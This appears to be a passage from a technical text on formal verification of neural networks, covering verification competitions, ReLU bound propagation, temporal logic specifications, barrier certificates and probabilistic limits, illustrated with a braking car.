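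The first version of the format allowed only one use of one network per file and had no nonlinear functions. Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe power-grid properties that involve sines and cosines, which the designers built into the network as extra layers. This puts part of the specification inside the network being tested, where a reviewer may not look for it. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, supports nonlinear operations and can declare several networks. It can therefore directly state monotonicity and global robustness, which both compare two runs of the same network.

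Neither version shows where −0.303532 comes from. Networks train better on inputs of similar size, so the developers of ACAS Xu subtract 19,791.091 from each distance in feet and divide by 60,261. The range from 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes −0.303532 to −0.298552, with the last digit rounded outwards so that the file covers the whole region. If an engineer doing this conversion by hand mistakenly started from metres, the range would become −0.3208 to −0.3193, which looks just as plausible but does not overlap the right one. The verifier would still return a correct proof, but it would not apply to the distances the engineer meant to check.

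*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) calls this the embedding gap and offers a specification language to close it. The user writes the property in feet and radians, so a reviewer can check a number such as "1500" against the requirement. The user also includes the rescaling as an ordinary function in the same file, and Vehicle's compiler uses it to work out the constraints on the network's inputs. From the same file, the compiler can also produce a training objective that rewards the network for satisfying the property, and a statement for the proof assistant Agda, so that a proof about a larger program can use the result.

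This works when the conversion is a simple formula such as subtracting and dividing. It's much harder when one program turns a sentence into a vector and a separate network classifies it. The safeNLP benchmark in the same competition is an example. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, computed a vector of 30 numbers for each rewording and drew the smallest box around those vectors. The box may leave out other rewordings. It also certainly contains many points that don't correspond to any sentence, and a counterexample at such a point may not matter.

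### A small proof by hand

Most verified networks consist of layers of neurons that each compute a weighted sum and pass it through the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two such neurons is enough to show how a proof works. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation finds an interval of possible values at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but inconclusive, because 2 is more than 1.5. The method bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that the two cannot both be at 1.

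Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ recovers the bound y ≤ 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

There is also a way to prove this without splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z). Putting that line in place of each ReLU gives

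y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because x₁ and x₂ cancel. Modern verifiers use bounds of this kind, which are formulas in the inputs rather than plain numbers and so keep track of how neurons depend on each other. They still lose something. Where x₁ = x₂ the true output is 0, and the bound allows 1. In a deep network, each layer adds to the gap left by the one before.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

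Tools combine the two ideas. Bound propagation computes limits on every neuron, layer by layer, and branch and bound splits the problem wherever the limits are too loose:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole region X. If they lie inside Y, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, search X for an input that breaks the property, usually by following the network's gradient. If the search finds one, the property is false.
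3. If neither step succeeds, pick a neuron whose sum might be positive or negative and split the problem into those two cases, or cut X itself in half.
4. Repeat for each part until every part has a proof or some part has a counterexample.

For ReLU networks, splitting on neurons gives a complete method, at least in exact arithmetic. Once the sign of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function on what remains of X, and standard linear programming settles the question. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds help by fixing most neurons' signs at the start and ruling out most cases long before every sign is fixed.

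No known method avoids this growth in every case. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The first half of the proof is that the problem is in the class NP because a violation is easy to check. Given the sign of each neuron, a linear program finds the offending input quickly.

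The other half of the proof shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(b − a − c). When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, this gives 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. To rule out values in between, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The output is the sum of all these terms, none of which can be negative. Then "the output is always greater than 0" is false exactly when the clauses can all be true together. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) later repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the result holds even with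 a single hidden layer.

This is a statement about the worst case. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in much this way, and four tools solved them all. The benchmark can also expose verifiers that give wrong answers, because its designers know the right ones in advance. It revealed 14 errors by one tool.

### What verifiers can handle

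VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, is the best public measure of the state of the art. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each made up of one network, one property and one time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, settling 2,575 instances across 16 regular benchmarks. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress.

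The table gives the winner's 2026 results on seven of the benchmarks. Time limits are averages per instance.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence labels | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
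| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, where the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances, each within about two minutes.

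The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, just as the number of bits is for circuits. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The shares also depend on how designers pick instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that a basic method could verify, to keep the test hard. On a less selective set of 60,000 instances, from six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% with 1,000 seconds per image.

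Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool could prove more than 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and a false "holds" would probably go unnoticed on this one because the designers had removed almost every instance with a known violation.

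Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, for its developers over two months. The tool settled 3,108 instances without a recorded error. That is good evidence that its answers are correct, but only for the instances where another tool's counterexample could have exposed a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds, which would make it matter much less who or what wrote the tool.

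Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, even some counterexamples reported in good faith broke the property on one machine and not on another. A designer can avoid most disputes over such cases by leaving a margin in the specification. If the brakes need a request of at least 6 m/s², requiring 6.01 from the network is barely stricter.

### An industrial case: how long a part will last

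In April 2023 the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published a joint study of formal methods for certifying machine-learning components. Its test case was a network that uses recent sensor readings to estimate the remaining useful life of a part, such as a bearing or pump. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out rather than on a fixed schedule.

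The usual ways of certifying aircraft software do not carry over to a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that test coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have exercised, reaches 100% too easily on a network to be informative. An engineer also cannot trace a single weight back to a requirement, as certification requires for lines of code. The study therefore proposed using proofs about the trained network as evidence for some of EASA's objectives.

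Collins also entered its three networks in VNN-COMP, with three kinds of property:

- Robustness: if between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5 to 40%, the estimate changes only within a set limit.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift by 5 to 20% in the direction that indicates wear, the estimated life does not go up.
- If-then rules: if the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

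In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Computing power is no longer the obstacle for networks of this size. Engineers still have to decide what to do about the 17 counterexamples. A counterexample might mean that the network is faulty, or that the limit is too tight for a 40% change in the readings.

Aviation engineers use some of these words differently. In Cofer's slides, "stability" means what researchers call local robustness. "Robustness" there concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. Anyone comparing a research paper with a certification document should check which sense applies.

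Proofs of this kind find faults. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used the verifier Marabou to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft within 2,750 m that is flying in the same direction. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

### What these properties are worth

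A remaining-life estimator that returned 100 hours whatever the sensors showed would be robust, because its output never changes, and monotonic, because its output never increases. Only the if-then rules could show that it is wrong. Robustness and monotonicity restrict how outputs relate to each other, so someone must still state which outputs are correct.

Local robustness does include a right answer, the label c, but only around inputs that someone has sampled and labelled. The car's camera image has 1.8 million colour values, and a typical tolerance is 8 brightness levels out of 255. At that tolerance, a proof around one photograph of a lorry covers every image in which no value differs from the photograph by more than 8 levels. The next frame from the same camera will almost certainly fall outside that range, since one pixel on the edge of the lorry changing from grey to white is enough.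 Proofs around any number of photographs therefore don't establish that the network recognises lorries in general.

A specification can allow realistic changes instead of arbitrary noise. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for small camera movements, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 instances. But the movements are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the braking car travels in half a microsecond at 20 m/s.

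A network can be provably robust and still be wrong. If c is the network's own answer rather than the true label, a proof may show only that the network mistakes the grey lorry for sky under every slight disturbance. Using the true label fixes this at the sampled image, but not necessarily at every image near it. Suppose that in fog, a photograph of an empty road and one of the same road with a pedestrian differ by at most 8 levels in every pixel. If the specification requires robustness to changes of that size around the first photograph, it requires the network to return "no obstacle" for the second, which is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits within the permitted tolerance until people read them as different digits, and provably robust networks often still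 gave the original answer.

Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. One classifier trained for verification in the 2026 competition, which tolerates 8 levels of noise, labels 57% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 35% of them. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the same images correctly. A car maker that chose the robust network because it could be certified would have a worse detector. Seshia and colleagues argue that robustness has to be tied to its effect on the whole system, because some misclassifications matter more than others.

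These objections apply most strongly to images. When a network has only a handful of physical inputs, X can be its entire operating range, leaving no inputs unsampled. The properties in the Cersyve benchmark, which cover control tasks with two to six variables, must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 instances, half of them with proofs. The brake network with inputs d and v is another such case. Cofer expected the first highly critical uses of networks in aircraft to be those with a few well-defined sensor readings. The most useful thing to know about a verified network is therefore how much of its operating range X covers, which for the ACAS Xu property above is one part in forty million.

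## Stating requirements over time and proving them for neural controllers

A neural network controlling a car acts many times a second. Each action changes the car's speed and position, and the next action depends on the new values. A proof about a single pass through the network therefore does not show that the car stops in time. Requirements for this loop need a language that can express time, and a proof has to cover the network and the car's motion together.

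### Always, eventually, until

The usual starting point is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It combines statements about a single state, such as "the car is standing", using "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (→), and adds four operators for time.

| Formula | Meaning | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step | The brakes are on at the next step |
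| G p | p holds now and at every later moment | The car never touches the obstacle |
| F p | p holds now or at some later moment | The car eventually stands |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment until then | The car keeps braking until it stands |

The operators also nest, and their order matters. "F G standing" means that the car eventually stops for good. A car in stop-and-go traffic satisfies only "G F standing", which means that it always stops again later. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

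G F office₁ ∧ G F office₂ ∧ G (busy → ¬conference) ∧ F break room.

LTL works with steps and yes/no statements, which doesn't suit distances and speeds. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, describes real-valued quantities in continuous time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and its operators can carry time bounds in seconds, counted from the present moment. Two requirements for the car are:

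G (d ≥ 2)
G (detected → F₀,₄ (v ≤ 0.1))

The upper formula means that the car always stays at least 2 m from the obstacle. The lower one means that the car has almost stopped within four seconds of any detection. A designer needs both, because a car whose network never detects anything satisfies the lower formula and still drives into the obstacle.

Time bounds on "until" need particular care because published definitions differ. One example is "braking U₁,₄ standing", where U₁,₄ is "until" with bounds of 1 and 4 seconds. The definition in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) requires the car to brake from the present moment until it stands. The definition in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) doesn't require braking during the first second. The rule printed in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of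 Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) swaps the two parts, so the car would have to stand until it brakes. Anyone who moves a formula from one tool to another should test it on a run where the answer is obvious.

### Scoring a run

A car that stops 2.01 m from the obstacle and one that stops 6.7 m from it both satisfy G (d ≥ 2), but an engineer would want to know which is which. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined a score for this purpose for a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, is another of the original sources. The score, called robustness and written ρ, follows the structure of the formula:

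- For x ≥ c, it is x − c.
- For "not φ", it is the score of φ with its sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the lower of the two scores, and for "φ or ψ" the higher.
- For G φ, it is the lowest score φ has at any moment in the interval, and for F φ the highest.
- For φ U ψ, take each moment at which ψ might come true, and find the lower of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score up to then. The highest of these values is the score.

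Suppose the car detects the obstacle at 50 m. It needs 43.3 m to stop, so its smallest distance is 6.7 m and the score of G (d ≥ 2) is 6.7 − 2 = 4.7. If it detects the obstacle at 44 m, it stops with 0.7 m left and the score is −1.3. The car does not hit the obstacle, but the run violates the formula by 1.3 m.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it does not, and a score of zero is inconclusive. The size of the score is also a conservative estimate of how much the signal could change before the verdict changes. In the run that starts at 50 m, every distance reading could be wrong by up to 4.7 m and the true distance would still never fall below 2 m.

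Combining scores in different units can hide differences in safety margin. If a designer joins G (d ≥ 2) and F₀,₄ (v ≤ 0.1) with "and", the first part scores 4.7 metres and the second 0.1 metres per second, so the total is the smaller number, 0.1. A run that stops with only 2.2 m left also scores 0.1. To avoid this, designers usually divide each quantity by a typical value before comparing it with its threshold.

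Engineers use the score to search for failures, an approach called falsification. Starting distances of 60, 50 and 46 m give scores of 14.7, 4.7 and 0.7, so a search program moves toward shorter distances and soon tries 44 m. Like other testing, falsification can find violations but cannot rule them out.

### Turning the formula into an invariant

A proof that covers every run needs an invariant that leaves the car room to stop. The condition "d ≥ 2" is not an invariant, because a car 2 m from the obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s satisfies the condition now but violates it a moment later.

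A car that brakes at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop, and its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. If it first travels for T seconds at its old speed, it covers another vT metres. With v = 20, b = 6 and T = 0.5, these two terms give the familiar 43.3 m. The invariant is therefore

d ≥ 2 + v²/(2b).

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving such statements about hybrid systems, and KeYmaera X is its theorem prover. It describes the system as a small program that can contain differential equations. In the version below, T is the longest time between two decisions of the controller rather than a delay in the brakes:

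```
ctrl  =  ( ?(d ≥ 2 + v·T + v²/(2b)); a := 0 )  ∪  ( a := −b )
plant =  t := 0; { d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }

d ≥ 2 + v²/(2b)  →  [ (ctrl; plant)* ] d ≥ 2
```

The symbol ∪ means a choice. The controller may cruise (a := 0) if the test after the question mark succeeds, and it may always brake. Then the car moves according to the equations for at most T seconds. The star repeats this any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The last line means that if the car starts with enough room to stop, it keeps 2 m from the obstacle however long it drives.

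The proof has to show that one round preserves the invariant. If the car cruises, v stays the same and d shrinks by at most vT, and the test has already ensured that d can shrink by that much without violating the invariant. If the car brakes, d − v²/(2b) changes at the rate −v + v = 0, so it stays constant. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the invariant implies d ≥ 2. Because the motion may end at any moment before T, the proof also covers the states between decisions, which the model with half-second steps left out.

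Because b and T are symbols, one proof covers every car. With the usual values, the car may cruise until 45.3 m. On ice, where b = 2 m/s², the same theorem gives 112 m.

The program also allows either cruising or braking wherever both are safe. Researchers call such a description a control envelope. It is useful for neural networks because the proof applies to any controller that stays inside the envelope, however it chooses its actions.

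### Safe distances on real roads

Usually the obstacle is another car, and it moves. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), extends the stopping distance to this case. The rear car must keep at least

d_safe = max(0, v_r T + ½aT² + (v_r + aT)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)),

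where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst on every count. The rear car accelerates at the rate a throughout its reaction time T and then brakes only at b_min, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. With a stationary obstacle (v_f = 0) and no acceleration (a = 0), the formula gives the 43.3 m above.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with T = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 22 m. If the designer assumes that the rear car can count on only 4 m/s² of braking instead of 6, the safe distance rises to 40 m. A reader who doesn't know the parameters therefore learns little from a proof that a car obeys RSS.

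If the distance falls below d_safe, the situation counts as dangerous and the car must make a "proper response", which here means braking at b_min or harder after the reaction time. As *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains, the aim is that a car never causes an accident, a weaker goal than never being in one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal safety theorems for RSS, one for cars driving in the same direction and one for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both share responsibility for braking.

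Researchers have treated traffic law in the same way. The German road traffic regulations require a driver to keep a large enough distance from the car in front. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses a temporal-logic version of this rule that amounts to

G (precedes(other, own) → keeps_safe_distance(own, other)),

where "keeps_safe_distance" is true if the gap exceeds a threshold calculated from both speeds and the reaction time. Its developers chose to check the rule by formal verification because a rule written into the model's prompt can be ambiguous.

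Formal traffic rules typically start with "always". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists formal versions of German rules for interstates, dual carriageways and intersections, and of marine law, and notes that most of them use it. Its own formulas describe dangerous situations that a test should produce, so they mostly use "eventually" and "until". The range of rules that have been formalised has grown slowly. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that earlier STL versions handled speed limits, lane keeping and the RSS distance but not overtaking or merging in turn. This is probably because distance rules reduce to physics, while a rule about overtaking depends on what other drivers are doing and why.

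### Following every run at once

Now suppose a neural network makes the decisions. The most direct way to check the closed loop is set-based reachability, which follows a whole set of states instead of a single run:

1. Begin with a set that contains every starting state, for example all distances from 50 to 52 m and all speeds from 19 to 20 m/s.
2. Use a network verifier's bounds to compute a set that contains every output the network can give on these states.
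3. Use the differential equations to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach before the controller's next decision.
4. If this set overlaps the unsafe states, stop with "unknown", or split the starting set and try again. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new set.

If the sets never touch the unsafe states, the system is safe up to the time where the calculation ended.

Each step of the computation adds some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step treats them as reachable. Suppose a square set of states turns by 45 degrees in each step, and the tool can store only upright squares. The smallest upright square around the turned one is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed set is 16 times as wide. Even an excess of 5% per step compounds. If the controller acts ten times a second, the computed set is about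 11 times too wide after five seconds and about five trillion times too wide after a minute.

Tools limit this error growth by using more flexible shapes and tracking how the network's output depends on the state. A controller that pulls the system strongly towards one state also helps, since the true set then shrinks while the error grows. If the computed set fits back inside the starting set, which it usually does not, the same steps repeat forever and the proof holds for unlimited time.

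ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, shows what current tools can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers (*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). The benchmarks contain 23 instances, each pairing a controller with a requirement and a set of starting states. The table marks an instance "proved" or "violated" if at least one tool reached that result.

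| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved |
| Cart with rotating weight (3 controllers) | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 3 proved |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance (8 instances) | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | 3 proved, 5 violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 1 proved, 1 violated |
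| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved |
| Robot navigation (2 controllers) | 4 | 6 s | 2 proved |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only from a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsettled |

The tools settled 21 of the 23 instances, essentially the same ones as in 2025. The problems are small, and no network has more than a thousand neurons. The two unsolved cases, pole balancing and docking, have only four variables each. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 s, so ten seconds of control take 500 passes through the network, and each pass adds error. For docking, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit in the specification, and the developers of the tool CORA report that their reachable set "explodes over time".

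Some of the proofs also cover less than the original problem. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to an advisory with several accelerations, but the tools could assume either the middle one or the one that looks worst at each step. The tool immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found a violation on the single pendulum, which the other three tools proved safe.

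The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the navigation controller trained the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

The cruise-control proof takes a few seconds at most to compute and covers only the first five seconds after the car in front begins to slow down. This kind of limit is harmless for emergency braking, because the manoeuvre ends when the car stops, 3.8 s after detection. But a controller that runs throughout a journey needs a proof that holds however long it runs.

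### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function is a certificate that works for unlimited time. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x, and three inequalities make it a proof of safety:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
Ḃ(x) ≤ −αB(x) for every state with B(x) ≤ 0.

Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, and α ≥ 0 is a constant the designer picks. The third inequality lets B rise while it is well below zero, but more slowly as it approaches zero and not at all once it gets there. Under mild smoothness conditions, a run that starts with B at or below zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state, and proving this doesn't require computing any runs.

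The invariant for the car gives the barrier function B = 2 + v²/12 − d. Suppose the network requests a deceleration f(d, v) and the brakes deliver it immediately. Then Ḃ = v(1 − f/6). With α = 2 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the third inequality lets the car cruise until d falls to 45.3 m. It requires a deceleration of at least 3.2 m/s² at 40 m, and requires the full 6 m/s² at 35.3 m, where B reaches zero. This is a much better specification for the network than "at least 6 m/s² everywhere below 45 m", because it permits gentle braking wherever that is safe.

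A Lyapunov function does the same for a liveness property, that the system settles at a target state. It satisfies

V(x) = 0 at the target, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V̇(x) < 0 everywhere else.

V is a continuous version of the decreasing quantity in a liveness proof. For the braking car's speed v, V = v² works because V̇ = −12v is negative while the car moves. A convergence proof usually also requires runs to stay in a bounded region.

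For most systems no one can write down B or V by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it. The usual cycle has four steps:

1. Choose sample states and train the candidate until the inequalities hold at all of them.
2. Ask a verifier whether any state in the whole region breaks an inequality.
3. If it finds one, add that state and some neighbours to the samples and train again.
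4. If it proves that there is none, the candidate is a certificate.

Only the check in step 2 has to be sound. The training can be unreliable, because a bad candidate fails the check. But the cycle may never end, and then the designer does not know whether the controller is unsafe or the candidate has the wrong shape. Many methods therefore train the controller along with the candidate, to make the controller easier to certify. Related certificates bound the probability of failure in systems with random disturbances, and others combine proofs about separate parts of a system.

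Network size is the main obstacle. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) report in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that earlier work with guarantees for unlimited time had handled networks of at most about 30 neurons in comparable settings. In continuous time, researchers had verified learned certificates only for simple linear controllers.

### Reusing a proved envelope

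Teuber and colleagues avoid learning a certificate by starting from a control envelope that someone has already proved safe. Their method turns the envelope into a requirement on the network alone. For the braking car it would be:

for every d and v with d ≥ 2 + v²/12,
if the network chooses to cruise, then d ≥ 2 + v/2 + v²/12.

This has the familiar form "for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y", where X is the invariant and Y is the set of actions the envelope permits. At 40 m and 20 m/s, for instance, the network has to brake. If a verifier proves the statement, the car is safe for any length of trip, and nobody has to analyse the network and the differential equations together.

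However, such statements contain terms like v² and complicated combinations of "and" and "or", which most network verifiers could not handle. The team's tool replaces each curve with straight pieces, passes the resulting problems to an ordinary verifier and checks every apparent counterexample exactly. In an aircraft example, a naive translation could have produced up to 39 trillion problems, but the tool needed about 19,000.

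That example used networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 neurons, the largest the tool had handled. The team considered every encounter with an aircraft in level flight within the networks' input range, excluding "clear of conflict" advice. Of the eight networks they report on, two were safe and six were unsafe. In one counterexample, the network's advice changes from a climb to a steep descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

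In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to a car following another in one lane. Their invariant compares the points where the two cars would stop if both braked, much as RSS does, and allows the reaction time and braking force to vary. KeYmaera X checked the main theorem in about 15 seconds. They then trained a network in a highway simulator to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating.

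The verifier returned 14,917 regions where the network behaved unsafely. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes, and braking would have avoided all of them. When the researchers made the car in front brake hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs. Hard braking had been rare in its training because the simulated drivers almost never did it.

The researchers added random emergency braking to the training of a second network, which then had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions that the tests had missed, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes in the same braking scenario.

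The work also revealed faults in the simulator. In its default settings, the action "brake" could make the car speed up, contrary to the written specification. In 40 of the braking runs and 181 of the ordinary ones, the simulated car crashed even though it braked as the proof requires. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, which disappeared with smaller steps. When a proof and a simulation disagree, either may be wrong, so it is worth comparing them before trusting either.

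### Choosing a method

Reachability is the natural choice for a manoeuvre that ends within seconds, such as emergency braking. It needs only the system's equations, the network and the starting set, without any insight into why the controller works. It becomes unattractive once the horizon reaches hundreds of control steps or the starting set is wide.

The designer of a system that runs indefinitely needs a certificate. If control engineers already know a safe envelope, as they do for following distances and some aircraft encounters, it makes sense to reuse it. Otherwise, the designer can learn a barrier function, but this is realistic mainly for small networks with few state variables.

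When neither approach succeeds, because the network is too large or counterexamples keep appearing, the remaining option is to leave the network unverified and add a verified fallback controller. A runtime monitor checks each action against the envelope before the car carries it out. If the action is outside the envelope, the fallback controller takes over and brakes. A variant called shielding instead picks the network's highest-rated action within the envelope.

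Prebet and colleagues tried both safeguards on their first network. In the scenario where it had crashed in 99.6% of runs, it did not crash in 1,000 runs with either safeguard, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The network's size does not affect this method, since the monitor checks only the network's outputs.

The method depends on having a safe fallback action. A car can nearly always brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a robot holding a patient cannot safely let go. The method also depends on correct measurements. The monitor compares d with 2 + vT + v²/(2b), and in the braking car d comes from the camera network. If that network reports an obstacle at 60 m when it is really at 40 m, the monitor lets the car cruise.

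## Stating limits on the probability of harm

Any camera network will sometimes miss an obstacle. The requirement that the braking car always keeps d at or above 2 m therefore fails, and a verifier will return a run in which the network misses the obstacle in consecutive frames. This counterexample is valid, but it does not show whether such a run happens once in ten encounters or once in ten million.

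A specification should replace "never" with "with probability at most p" for failures that designers cannot remove but whose frequency they can estimate, or at least bound. It can keep "never" everywhere else. The car's designers can still prove that it stops in time whenever the network detects the obstacle at 45.3 m or more, and state a separate limit on the probability of detection at a shorter distance. The argument is easier to review because the probability enters it at only one point.

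### Temporal logic with probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, adds an operator P to the temporal operators.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≥0.999 [G (d ≥ 2)] | With probability at least 0.999, the car always stays at least 2 m from any obstacle |
| P≥1 [G (obstacle → P≥0.999 [F≤2 detected])] | Whenever an obstacle appears, the network detects it in that frame or one of the next two with probability at least 0.999 |
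| Pmax=? [F (d < 2)] | What is the highest probability that the car ever comes closer than 2 m? |

A limit for each obstacle is much weaker than the same limit for a whole trip. If a car meets 100 obstacles and may miss each with probability up to 0.001, the probability that it misses at least one can be as high as 10%.

In a Markov decision process, a formula with a threshold must hold for every policy. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes the queries Pmin=? and Pmax=? as a common extension of PCTL. They return the lowest and highest probabilities of an event over all policies, and the highest is the relevant one for a bad event.

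### Three chances to see the obstacle

Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and takes the first when the obstacle is 50 m away. Subtracting the stopping distance and the 2 m margin leaves 4.7 m, which the car covers in 0.23 s. The network must therefore detect the obstacle in one of the first three frames, at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 s. If it fails to detect the obstacle in each frame with probability 0.1, independently of the other frames, it fails in all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

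A model checker reaches this number by working backwards. Let V(s) be the highest probability of failure from state s. It is 1 in a failed state and 0 in any state from which failure is impossible. Everywhere else it satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

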